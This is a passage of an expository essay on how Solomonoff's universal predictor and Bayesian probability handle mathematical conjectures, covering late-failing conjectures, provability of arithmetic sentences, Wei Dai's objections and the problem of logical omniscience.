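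1. Let N(j) be the first n at which f(n) drops below 2⁻ʲ. This number may be astronomically large, but a short program can find it from j by calculating values of f.
2. Describing N(j) therefore takes only about as many bits as describing j, which is at most 2 log₂ j plus a constant. So M gives "N(j) 1s, then a 0" a probability of at least 1/j², times a constant.
3. Now consider any n from N(j − 1) up to just before N(j). The guarantee promises a chance below 2^(−(j−1)), but the failure at N(j) is still to come and alone contributes about 1/j².

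For j = 20, the two figures are about one in 500,000 and one in 400. The constant may delay the conflict, but from some j onwards the guarantee is false at every n. The cause is very large numbers that have short descriptions, such as a tower of ten 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Checking can never reach these numbers, but their short descriptions keep their probability from becoming negligible. So no program can calculate how many instances would be enough for a given degree of confidence, such as 99.9%.

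### Conjectures that failed late

Some real conjectures have passed every check for a long time and then turned out to be false.

| Conjecture | Holds at least up to | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,256 | 906,150,257 |
| The Mertens conjecture | 10¹⁶ | Unknown, but below e^(3.21 × 10⁶⁴) |
| π(x) stays below li(x) | 10¹⁹ | Unknown, but no higher than about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |

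In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The philosopher Alan Baker writes in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024) that Pólya had checked this up to 1,500. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails somewhere below e⁸³², Lehman found a specific counterexample in 1960, and Tanaka identified the smallest one in 1980.

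According to the Mertens conjecture, among the numbers up to any n that have no repeated prime factors, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number always differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a counterexample, and nobody has found one since. In 1987 János Pintz proved the upper bound on the smallest counterexample shown in the table, and later work has lowered it.

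The third conjecture is that the logarithmic integral li(x), the integral of 1/ln t up to x, always overestimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. It does so in every case anyone has calculated. But Littlewood proved in the 1910s that there are exceptions, and Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, gives an upper bound of 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ for the first one.

The universal predictor would recover from the first 0 in Pólya's sequence. It would lose 30 to 40 bits plus a constant at that term, since writing 906,150,257 takes 30 binary digits and a few more bits to mark where they end. The 0 would rule out the program "print 1 forever", and weight would move to programs that fit all the terms so far, such as one that counts prime factors. Because the sequence is computable, the predictor's total loss stays bounded.

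M's error about π(x) and li(x) would last longer than anyone could wait. A program that calculates both quantities and compares them might take 1,000 bits. It makes the same predictions as "print 1 forever" until the first exception, so no feasible check can distinguish them, and the shorter program keeps its advantage of 980 bits. Because M's confidence depends only on the bits it has seen, the same number of 1s makes it as confident in Goldbach's conjecture as in the claim that π(x) stays below li(x), which Littlewood refuted over a century ago. Mathematicians treat the two very differently because they also have proofs and heuristic arguments about how primes behave.

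We can't tell from three examples how often well-tested conjectures fail. People remember these examples because the failures are surprising, and mathematicians later proved many conjectures that had passed similar checks. For instance, Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 that every odd number from 7 up is a sum of three primes.

### Whether small numbers are a fair sample

Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, defended the more radical conclusion that checked instances give a general statement about numbers no support at all, although he accepted induction in the empirical sciences. He called a number minute if people can write it in decimal notation with ordinary exponents but no exponents on exponents. Every instance we can check is minute, and infinitely many numbers are not. Size also affects the properties of numbers; primes and squares, for example, become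 rarer as numbers grow. Any sample we can take is therefore biased in a way that matters, and Baker concluded that it deserves no weight. Gottlob Frege had made a similar complaint in 1884, arguing that one place in space is as good as another for an ordinary induction, but that positions in the number series differ.

Sean Walsh and Dan Waxman replied that observations in science are also biased, because they all come from our own neighbourhood in space and time. Baker answers that we have no prior reason to think that being near us changes how physical things behave, whereas we know that size changes how numbers behave. Baker's answer seems right, and Paseau also doubts that Walsh and Waxman's reply does much damage.

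A second reply, from William D'Alessandro, concerns Baker's choice of boundary. Baker offered only one candidate for a conjecture that holds for all minute numbers but fails later, the claim that π(x) stays below li(x), and he relied on an old and enormous bound for where it first fails. The newer bound of about 10³¹⁶ is minute. Even Pintz's bound for the Mertens conjecture, roughly 10 to the power of a 65-digit number, fits on a line or two. The reply succeeds against "minute" as the boundary, but Baker could restate his argument with a lower one, because two of the three failures in the table still lie beyond anything computers have checked.

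Paseau's own argument uses only probability. If a general statement has a positive probability, then the probabilities that successive blocks of numbers pass must multiply to more than 0, so all but finitely many blocks must be more likely to pass than the first. If checking the first block raises the probability of the statement from 0.7 to 0.701, at most 248 other blocks of the same size can be less likely to pass than the first. This rules out the view that larger instances are always better evidence, and it makes it hard to maintain that small numbers are especially poor evidence. A sceptic can still hold that any single range is unrepresentative, which Paseau thinks is the best version of the sceptical view.

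Paseau shows that almost all the support that instances can give must also come from some initial stretch of the numbers, but his argument does not establish how long that stretch is. For M, the result about slow convergence implies that no program can calculate its length for every degree of confidence. A sceptic can therefore accept Paseau's argument and still hold that the numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ are only a tiny part of the stretch.

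Baker still thinks that small numbers are a biased sample, but he now argues that the bias helps. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall short of a supposed limit on human strength, that is better evidence for the limit than if 1,000 randomly chosen people do. The numbers up to 1,000 are a severe test in the same way, because they include the smallest prime, the smallest perfect number and rare combinations such as 144, which is both a square and a Fibonacci number. He also observes that mathematicians test the smallest numbers first and seldom sample larger ones at random, even when this would be easy.

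This gives a good reason to take the first thousand cases seriously when a conjecture is about properties such as being prime or square. It helps less where size itself causes the failure. Baker allows for this and gives the example of writing a number as a sum of two cubes in three different ways, which first becomes possible at 87,539,319. He also notes, correctly, that Pólya's evidence could be good even though the conjecture was false, but this means that what he calls "substantive support" is compatible with a failure just beyond the checked range.

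The universal predictor answers part of the original objection without any argument about severe tests, because it does not assume that large numbers resemble small ones. For every N, its mixture contains a program that prints N 1s and then a 0, and the program has more weight if N has a shorter description. Checking removes the programs that print their 0 within the checked range. But suppose "print 1 forever" takes 20 bits and "print 1s up to a tower of ten 10s, then a 0" takes 60. The first has about a trillion times the weight of the second before any check, and the same advantage after 2 × 10¹⁸ checks, because both programs predicted every bit correctly. The preference for "always" over "until some number we can't reach" comes entirely from the prior. Baker's original argument was right on this point, and a Bayesian can resist his conclusion only by defending the prior.

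Description length is a partial defence, because a break at an arbitrary large number needs a long description and it seems reasonable to give such a break little weight. But the first counterexample to a simply stated conjecture has a short description however large it is, because a program of perhaps a thousand bits can search for it and print it. The choice of universal machine also matters. On a machine designed so that a very short program prints 10³⁰ 1s and then a 0, the predictor would predict that Goldbach's conjecture fails at that point, and no check we could feasibly run would correct it. We can exclude such machines as rigged, but doing so assumes that a break at 10³⁰ is less natural than no break.

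## Predicting which sentences are provable

In sequence (b), bit n is 1 if PA proves the nth sentence of arithmetic and 0 if it doesn't. No program prints this sequence, so the guarantee for computable sequences does not apply. But some parts of it are computable, and on those the predictor behaves just as it did with Goldbach's conjecture.

### Sentences about addition

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that a few simple axioms about addition settle every sentence that mentions addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is the sum of two equal numbers, or one more than such a sum". PA proves those axioms, so for each such sentence it proves either the sentence or its negation, and never both if PA is consistent. A program can therefore find out whether the sentence is a theorem by searching through the proofs of PA until it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation.

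The search program for PA was roughly 10,000 bits long, and checking for negations adds a few hundred. The universal predictor's total loss on this restricted sequence is at most the length of the program, however many sentences the sequence contains. The program's running time doesn't affect M, but it would matter to any predictor with limited computing time. Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that the time any decision procedure needs for the hardest addition sentences grows at least doubly exponentially with their length.

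Once multiplication is allowed, sentences can describe the running of any program, and no procedure decides which of them PA proves.

### What the full sequence costs

M's probability for the first n bits of the full sequence falls towards 0 as n grows, because random programs print any given uncomputable sequence with probability 0. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) credits this to a 1956 theorem by De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro. Suppose a program chosen by coin flips printed the sequence with positive probability. Then after some opening series of flips, more than half of all continuations would print it. Another program could fix that opening, simulate the continuations, and print each bit as soon as more than half of them agreed on it. That program would print the whole sequence, which is impossible because the sequence is uncomputable.

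The total loss is minus the logarithm of M's probability, so it grows without limit, but it grows very slowly because the theorems are computably enumerable. Suppose that sentences 2, 3 and 7 are the only theorems among the first eight, and that we know only that there are three. We search through proofs until we have proved three of the eight. The other five then have no proof, so we can write 01100010. If we had been told there were two, we would have stopped too early and written a 0 for one of the theorems, and if we had been told four, we would have searched forever.

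The count only tells us how long to search. Levin's *Forbidden Information* mentions a similar observation by Janis Barzdin from 1968, that to find all the programs that halt, one only needs to know which of them takes longest.

To turn this into a bound on M's loss, consider a machine that runs on coin flips as follows.

1. It uses some flips to choose a whole number j, with probability proportional to 1/j².
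2. It uses j more flips to choose a count below 2ʲ.
3. It searches for proofs until that many of the first 2ʲ sentences have turned up, and then prints all 2ʲ bits.

For the first n sentences, the relevant j is log₂ n, rounded up. The machine picks this j and the right count with a probability of about 2⁻ʲ/j², times a constant. The universal machine can imitate this one, so M dominates it, and taking logarithms gives

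total loss on the first n sentences ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + a constant.

For the first million sentences, the two growing terms add up to about 20 + 9 = 29 bits. The constant is much larger, about 10,000 bits, because it includes the code for the proof search. So the predictor can give the right answer a probability below 1/2 at most about 10,000 times in the first million sentences. For the first trillion, this limit is only about 22 higher. The same bound holds for the halting sequence, where we would run the first n programs in parallel until the right number had halted.

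This agrees with the first part of a lemma that Barzdin proved in 1968. In the version quoted in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008), every computably enumerable set has a constant c such that, given n, log n + c bits are enough to describe which of the first n numbers belong to the set. M is not given n, and the extra 2 log log n comes from choosing j.

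There is little room to improve the bound for computably enumerable sets in general. Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, cites a set whose first n membership bits take at least log n bits to describe, for every n. If M gave the right string a probability much higher than 1/n, the string would have a description shorter than log n bits, so M's loss on this set is at least log n minus a constant. Kummer also proves that a program that isn't given n and has to stop after exactly n bits can need about 2 log n bits. This doesn't contradict the bound above, because programs contribute to M(x) if their output begins with x, even if they don't stop there.

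### Computable predictors

The second part of Barzdin's lemma concerns programs with a time limit. There is a computably enumerable set such that, for any computable limit on running time, the shortest program that prints the first n membership bits within the limit has a length of at least some fixed fraction of n. A standard coding method turns a computable predictor's loss of L bits into a description of about L bits that a program can decode in a computable time. A small loss would therefore give a short program of this kind, so every computable predictor's loss on this set grows in proportion to n. The fraction depends on the predictor and may be tiny. The table uses an assumed value of a thousandth of a bit per number.

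| First n numbers | Bound on M's loss, without the constant | Loss of a computable predictor at 0.001 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 17 bits | 1 bit |
| A million | 29 bits | 1,000 bits |
| A billion | 40 bits | 1 million bits |
| A trillion | 50 bits | 1 billion bits |

The theorems of PA are not quite as hard as this, because only some sentences are about Barzdin's set. With an ordinary numbering, the first n sentences include "m belongs to the set" for every m up to some fixed root of n, say the tenth root. If PA proves only the true ones among these, every computable predictor's loss on the theorem sequence grows at least in proportion to that root. This is still far faster than log n. (By the same reasoning, M's own loss is at least about a tenth of log n, minus a constant.)

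M has this advantage because of how its definition treats programs that stall. In the coin-flip machine above, a count that is too low eventually leads to a wrong 0, and the data rule it out. A count that is too high makes the machine search forever, so it prints nothing and adds nothing to M. Someone who tries to approximate M can't tell such a search from one that is about to find its last proof. Calculating M's probability that a sentence is provable is therefore as hard as deciding whether it is provable. M predicts theorems well because its definition already takes the outcomes of all these searches into account, not because it reasons about the sentences.

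The sequence also needs a source for the zeros that mark sentences PA neither proves nor refutes. A stronger theory can supply some of them. Ordinary set theory, for example, proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA cannot prove its own consistency. But no program can list all the unprovable sentences without error, because combining it with a program that lists the theorems would decide provability, which is impossible. If we instead write a 0 whenever a proof search of fixed length fails, the sequence becomes computable, but M learns to predict whether that search succeeds rather than whether a proof exists.

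### A complete verdict on arithmetic

In the theorem sequence, a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes gets a 0, and so does its negation. A completion of PA, also called a complete consistent extension, is instead a consistent theory that contains every theorem of PA and, for each sentence, either the sentence or its negation. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) represents a completion as an infinite bit sequence whose nth bit is 1 exactly if the theory contains the nth formula.

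If PA is consistent, it has uncountably many completions, since each undecided sentence can go either way. None of them is computable, by Gödel's theorem, so M gives each one probability 0. But this does not settle how much probability M gives to all of them together. Fair coin flips also have probability 0 of producing any particular sequence, yet they produce an uncomputable one with probability 1. Levin gives the example of generating strings that no program can compress to half their length: "Algorithms fail, but a set of dice does a perfect job!" He adds that there are artificial theories that no program can complete, but that can be completed with 99% probability by choosing axioms at random from a list of pairs.

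PA is not one of them. Bienvenu and Porter credit Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare with proving in 1972 that no randomised program outputs a completion of PA with positive probability. M therefore gives the set of completions probability 0. Bienvenu and Porter's own proof, which follows Levin and Frank Stephan, uses a program q whose answers to yes-or-no questions are chosen to make random guessers wrong. (By a standard trick, q can refer to its own code.) PA can prove what a program answers once it has answered, so every completion must agree with q's answers. To push the probability that M gives the completions below 1/8, q does the following.

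1. It sets aside 16 questions and finds a length N such that the sentences "q answers yes to question 1", "q answers yes to question 2" and so on are all among the first N sentences.
2. It approximates M from below, and adds up the probabilities of all N-bit strings that agree with its answers so far.
3. If the total reaches 1/8, it takes a question it hasn't answered yet. Either the strings that predict "yes" or those that predict "no" have at least half of the total. It gives the answer that makes the heavier group wrong, which eliminates a probability of at least 1/16, and returns to step 2.

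M's probabilities for all the N-bit strings add up to at most 1, so q can do this at most 16 times and never runs out of questions. After q's last answer, the strings that agree with all its answers have a total probability of at most 1/8, and they include the first N bits of every completion. With 2ᵏ⁺¹ questions, the same method brings the total down to 2⁻ᵏ. Bienvenu and Porter call a set of this kind deep if a program can calculate from k a length at which the total is at most 2⁻ᵏ, as one can here.

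Levin shows that a randomised program correctly extends q-like answers to all questions of n bits with probability at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such questions, so for a million questions the chance is at most about one in a million, times the constant. Levin also describes a way of guessing how far to search that produces a consistent beginning of n bits with probability about 1/(n log² n). In bits, this is again log n + 2 log log n, or 29 for a million sentences. The beginning of a consistent verdict therefore takes fairly few bits, and M's probability of a consistent verdict reaches 0 only in the limit. A logical inductor, described in a later section, does better by giving the set of completions a positive probability.

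Mathematicians don't choose axioms at random. Gödel believed that they keep finding new ones by reflecting on the meaning of their concepts, in a way no machine can imitate, and that they might be able to settle every clearly posed question this way. Levin's main theorem is aimed at this hope. He proves that any set of correct answers to all n-bit questions shares nearly n bits of information with the opening digits of one particular number, which we can take to be the probability that a random program halts. Neither computation nor chance can increase the information a string has about such a target, except by unlikely luck. Levin then postulates that no physical process can do so either, and concludes that Gödel's hope fails. The theorem covers all methods made up of computation and chance, but whether it covers mathematicians depends on the postulate, which Levin says cannot be proved.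 Even if it does, a mathematician could still find a new axiom now and then, because the theorem only rules out answering all the questions.

One of the completions is the set of all true sentences. M does much worse on this sequence than on the theorems, because arithmetic can define the binary digits of the halting probability, which have no pattern a program could exploit. Sentences of the form "the mth digit is 1" appear often enough that M's loss on the true sentences grows at least as fast as some fixed root of n, rather than like log n. M would therefore predict provability very well but do no better than chance on some questions about truth.

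### Wei Dai's objections

Some critics consider this probability of 0 a defect in M itself. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling sealed boxes that output whether any given program halts. Scientists test a sample box for as long as they can and find no mistake. An AI that guards Earth against fraud uses a prior based on M that gives such boxes probability 0, so it concludes that the sample box was right every time by luck. Dai thinks that people would eventually believe the aliens and that the prior therefore fails to capture what we mean by induction.

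The story understates what the ideal M can do, at least for this box. If the scientists ask about programs in a fixed order, the answers form the halting sequence. M loses at most 29 bits plus a constant on the first million answers, so it would predict nearly all of them before the box gave them. The objection is stronger for a box that prints the digits of the halting probability, because M would lose about one bit per digit no matter how many correct digits the box had already printed.

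One could replace M with a prior based on machines that have such a box built in, but Dai points out that this prior gives probability 0 to boxes that solve the halting problem for those machines. He found the same flaw in his earlier suggestion of basing the prior on everything definable in set theory. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives the general argument, which relies on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A prior over everything a language can describe gives probability 0 to a device that correctly labels every sentence of that language true or false, because the language cannot describe the device. We can describe it, and most of us would consider it extremely unlikely but not impossible.

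A second argument comes from Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number not definable in fewer than eleven words" seems to define that number in ten. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Dai considers the first object whose probability under an arbitrary prior P is below some minute threshold that is easy to write down. This description of the object is short, so a truly universal prior should give the object a reasonable probability, but P does not. A natural objection is that the description doesn't let anyone compute the object unless P is computable, and M is only guaranteed to give weight to what programs can produce. Dai answers that we can't be sure physics is computable, so some device might find the object and show it to us.

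I think Dai is right that no precisely defined prior gives positive probability to everything we can describe. But the arguments apply to every such prior, so they give us no reason to prefer another one to M.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai that M is meant to predict about as well as any computable method, including that of a person who believes in uncomputable physics, and does not assume that the world is computable. If a person's predictions are computable, M's total log loss exceeds theirs by at most a constant on any sequence. Dai agreed that this seemed right for a pure prediction game, but recalled an example in which he thought a person could beat M.

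Dai's sequence is built from the busy beaver function, which outgrows every computable function. BB(n) is the largest number that a program of n bits can print before it stops. The sequence consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on, with the argument doubling each time. Suppose that M has read almost to the end of the block for BB(1024). A program that prints everything so far and eventually another 0 needs about 1,024 bits, because it has to specify a number at least as large as BB(1024). A program that prints the blocks through BB(512) and then 1s forever needs only about 512 bits. M therefore assigns a probability of only about 2⁻⁵¹² to another 0 ever appearing, whereas a mathematician who had worked out the pattern would be almost certain that one will.

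The mathematician is right about the 0, but this does not help predict the bits. Suppose that after r 1s in the current block, the mathematician gives the next bit a probability of 1/(r + 2) of being 0. These probabilities imply that a 0 is certain to come eventually. Over the whole block, however, the loss in bits exceeds the logarithm of BB(1024), which is far too large to write out, whereas M loses about 500 bits. Other computable choices have the same problem. If the probability that another 0 will eventually come never falls below some fixed level, the probability of an unbroken run of 1s must shrink towards 0 at a computable rate, and BB(1024) 1s are far too many for any reasonable rate. To keep the loss down, the mathematician would have to predict as though the 1s might well go on forever.

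Dai also tried counting wrong guesses instead of log loss. In his example, each bit is the opposite of the one to which M assigns the higher probability, so M guesses wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that M's probabilities would probably approach 1/2, so its log loss would be only a little more than a fair coin's. This follows from the guarantee. M never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so its loss is at least one bit at every step, but its total loss over n steps can't exceed a fair coin's n bits by more than a constant. The excess at each step must therefore shrink to 0.

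A small log loss doesn't guarantee good decisions. In another of Dai's examples, a player bets on each bit of the busy beaver sequence. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0, and a bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ either way. A person can see that always betting on 1 is best after the first few blocks. A player who relies on M will sometimes bet on 0, for instance when the current run is exactly twice as long as the previous block, because a short program could end the run there. These bets fail infinitely often, and the total shortfall grows without limit. Each failure loses only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and failures become extremely rare as the blocks grow, so Dai suggested a variant in which the blocks stay below a fixed length and failures continue at a steady rate.

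Yudkowsky's reply does not cover this case, because the person in Dai's example proves that one strategy pays more than another without calculating a probability for the next bit. The proof uses a definition of the sequence that no program can evaluate. Such proofs are not always available, and a player without one would have to judge how likely one strategy is to be better. Dai said that this would require a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he didn't have.

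## What logical omniscience is and what it implies for a Bayesian

Ordinary probability theory cannot supply the theory of mathematical uncertainty that Dai lacked, because its axioms require certainty about anything that follows from what a reasoner already believes. Textbooks rarely list this requirement among the axioms, but it follows from them in only three steps.

### From the axioms to a digit of π

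The axioms of probability say that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that a logical truth such as "B or not B" has probability 1, and that if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose that A implies B.

1. "B" and "not B" can't both be true, and one of them must be, so P(B) + P(not B) = 1.
2. Because A implies B, "A" and "not B" can't both be true either, so P(A or not B) = P(A) + P(not B).
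3. No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) + P(not B) ≤ 1. By step 1, P(not B) is 1 − P(B), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

A proof in PA uses finitely many axioms. Someone who is certain of each axiom must be certain of their conjunction. The conjunction implies the theorem, so the theorem also has probability 1, however long its proof is.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, in the sense that no consistent description of the numbers makes 1 + 1 = 2 true and the claim false. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives it probability 0. Most people who haven't looked up the digit would say 1/10, which the axioms rule out in both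 cases.

Mathematicians usually define probabilities over sets of possible outcomes rather than over sentences, but the result is the same. The digit is the same in every outcome, so the set of outcomes in which it is a 7 contains either all of them or none. The same problem arises for the mathematician who thought Goldbach's conjecture 95% likely to be true. That estimate is consistent with the connection between proof and truth, but it can satisfy all the axioms only if PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture.

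### What the Dutch book argument assumes

The classic defence of the axioms, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that anyone who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The argument assumes that someone who assigns probability p to a sentence will pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the sentence is true, and will sell such a ticket for any amount above p dollars.

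Suppose a friend has sealed a number in an envelope and hinted that it is a multiple of 9. A bettor gives this a probability of 0.6. The bettor gives only 0.4 to the claim that the number's digits add up to a multiple of 3, not knowing that this is true of every multiple of 9. A bookmaker sells the bettor a ticket on "multiple of 9" for 59 cents and buys one on the digit sum for 41 cents, which leaves the bettor 18 cents down before anyone opens the envelope.

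| Multiple of 9? | Digit sum a multiple of 3? | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1 | $1 | −$0.18 |
| No | Yes | $0 | $1 | −$1.18 |
| No | No | $0 | $0 | −$0.18 |
| Yes | No | $1 | $0 | +$0.82 |

The bettor loses in the first three rows and wins in the fourth. In the argument, the loss counts as certain because the fourth row is impossible, but the bettor doesn't know that. To the bettor, these are two fair bets, one of which might well pay off.

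If someone gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, a bookmaker can exploit them without knowing anything they don't, so the loss does reveal a fault in their own beliefs. The envelope bettor, by contrast, loses to a better-informed bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

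A newer defence of the axioms appeals to accuracy instead of money. If a person's probabilities violate the axioms, some other set of probabilities is closer to the truth in every possible world. This argument makes the same assumption. If the digit of π is not a 7, then probability 0 is more accurate than 1/10 in every logically possible world, but a person who hasn't calculated the digit can't tell whether the better number is 0 or 1.

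### Consequences, programs and truths

"Omniscience" can refer to different kinds of knowledge. The axioms require certainty about logical consequences. A stronger form would also include knowing whether each program will ever stop or print another bit. A still stronger form would include knowing every true sentence of arithmetic. The table shows which questions each form would settle. The last two columns assume that the conjecture is true but has no proof in PA.

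| Omniscience about | A distant digit of π | Goldbach's conjecture | The twin prime conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of PA | Settled | Can stay open | Can stay open |
| What every program does | Settled | Settled | Can stay open |
| Arithmetical truth | Settled | Settled | Settled |

PA can verify any finite calculation, which is why all three forms settle the digit. Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to the claim that one particular program never stops. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. Someone who knew which programs stop could tell, for any given pair, whether a larger one exists, but no single question of this kind is known to be equivalent to the conjecture.

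Adding one seemingly harmless axiom turns omniscience about logical consequences into omniscience about arithmetic truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a framework with such an axiom, which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. The axiom requires the probability of "every number has this property" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves each instance, so the first n instances together have probability 1 for every n, and the conjecture itself must have probability 1. The same reasoning extends to sentences of any complexity, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.

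No formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, as the property of having probability 1, and Tarski's theorem rules that out. Gaifman and Snir wanted arithmetic only as a background for beliefs about the physical world, and proposed that one need only define the probabilities of basic empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues reasonably object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language. If one ties certainty to provability rather than truth, arithmetic can define suitable functions, but they are still not computable.

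### What an omniscient reasoner cannot gain

A logically omniscient Bayesian can't learn any mathematics from a proof. Learning a sentence T changes the probability of a hypothesis H from P(H) to P(H and T)/P(T). If T is a theorem, P(T) is 1 and P(H and T) equals P(H), so the probability of H stays the same. Such a reasoner could have learned a good deal about Wiles when he published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would have learned nothing about the theorem itself.

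Computation has no value for such a reasoner either. Suppose someone offers $1 for naming the 87,653rd digit of π. A person who considers all ten digits equally likely can expect to win 10 cents by guessing, so a reliable calculation is worth up to 90 cents. A reasoner who satisfies the axioms gives the correct digit probability 1 from the start, so the calculation is worth nothing. The philosopher Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) discusses a remark by the statistician L. J. Savage that a person who followed the theory fully would have to compute the digit before betting on it, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

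One might accept both results on the grounds that Bayesian theory is about learning from observation, not about mathematics. But omniscience also causes trouble in empirical science, as Clark Glymour argued in 1980. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravitation gave the right value, and this greatly strengthened his confidence in it. Now let e be the advance of the perihelion and T the theory. Bayes' rule says

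P(T, given e) = P(T) × P(e, given T) / P(e).

Einstein was already certain of e, so P(e) = 1 and P(e | T) = 1, and conditioning on e leaves the probability of T unchanged. Even if slight doubt about the measurements lowers P(e) to 0.999, e can raise the probability of T by at most about 0.1% of its previous value.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two questions. One is why we still call the advance of Mercury's perihelion good evidence for Einstein's theory when it no longer changes anyone's mind. Garber thinks some version of a counterfactual answer will do, namely that the advance would raise our confidence if we hadn't known about it. The other question is how the advance actually raised Einstein's confidence in 1915. Garber's explanation is that Einstein, who already knew about the advance, learned that his theory implied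 it. A logically omniscient reasoner would have seen this as soon as the theory was stated and accounted for it in the theory's initial probability.

This diagnosis also explains why old evidence sometimes fails to help. If someone designs a theory to produce a known number, finding that it does so is no surprise and shouldn't raise confidence in the theory. More generally, Garber finds it absurd that Bayesian theory counts it as irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million, but not irrational not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

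### The Goldbach program inside M

M assigns no probabilities to sentences, so the derivation above doesn't apply to it directly. It is omniscient because M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and this total depends on what each program prints, whether or not anyone could find out.

Consider a program g that checks the even numbers from 4 up. It prints a 1 for each number that is a sum of two primes, and switches to printing 0s forever at the first exception. Suppose g is 500 bits long. Then it adds 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to c, the probability that a random program prints 1s forever, if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A mathematician who was 95% sure of the conjecture might count 95% of this weight when estimating c, but the definition of M includes either all of it or none, even before the predictor has seen any bits.

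This is consistent with the earlier result that M's confidence in an endless run of 1s starts very low and grows only as the instances come in, because M is uncertain only about which program is producing its data, never about what a given program prints. If we restrict the mixture to g, the probability of an endless run is 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, even before any data arrive. A person who learned that g was producing the bits would still be unsure whether a 0 would ever come, but M cannot represent that doubt. It also cannot represent a person's even odds on the bit from a short program that computes and prints the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π.

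Cutting programs off after a fixed number of steps doesn't introduce this kind of doubt. A program that is still calculating its first bit when time runs out adds nothing to the estimate for 0 or for 1, whereas an uncertain reasoner would split the program's weight between them.

For a finite string x, M(x) depends on whether programs ever print certain bits, so M has the form of omniscience that covers what every program does. The number c depends on more than this because it is a limit. For example, a program that prints a 1 for each pair of twin primes it finds adds its weight to c if and only if there are infinitely many pairs.

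M avoids Glymour's problem, but not in a way that helps a human scientist. Every program is in the mixture from the start, including those that calculate orbits from Einstein's equations. M would have moved weight towards these programs as astronomers' measurements of Mercury came in, decades before Einstein wrote the equations down. M has no counterpart to Einstein's discovery in 1915 that his theory fitted the old measurements.

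### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers accept all of this and regard omniscience as part of perfect rationality, which nobody has to attain. The best argument for this view starts from simple inferences. It seems irrational to believe "A" and "if A then B", have both in mind, and still doubt B. In first-order logic, steps this simple are enough to reach every logical consequence. If it is irrational to fail to take any one of these steps, a perfectly rational person must be logically omniscient. Sinan Dogramaci sets out this argument in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018), but rejects the conclusion. Smithies accepts it in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* (2015), and argues that our ordinary judgements of rationality support the ideal.

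The argument is good, but it covers only the consequences of what one believes, since no system of simple steps leads to every arithmetical truth. It also leaves out the work of taking the steps. Too much work is not an excuse for skipping a single easy inference, but it is a good excuse for not making a billion of them. A defender can answer that the work involved explains why we fall short of the ideal without changing the ideal, much as friction does not refute the theory of frictionless motion.

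The coherence ideal can point a limited reasoner in the wrong direction, whereas friction is often a small correction that an engineer can usually estimate. Suppose we must assign probabilities to "this digit of π is a 7" for many distant digits, about a tenth of which are 7s. Always answering 0 gives the coherent probability for about nine digits in ten, and always answering 1/10 never does. Yet the average squared error is about 0.10 for the first policy and 0.09 for the second. Under log loss, the first policy suffers an infinite loss at the first 7, while the second loses about 0.47 bits per digit.

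Logical omniscience is a harmless idealisation for coin tosses and card games, where anyone who understands the set-up can see the relevant implications. It is much less useful in a theory of learning mathematics, because it assumes the learning has already happened. The next section explains why no computer program can meet this ideal.

### Probabilities that change with thinking

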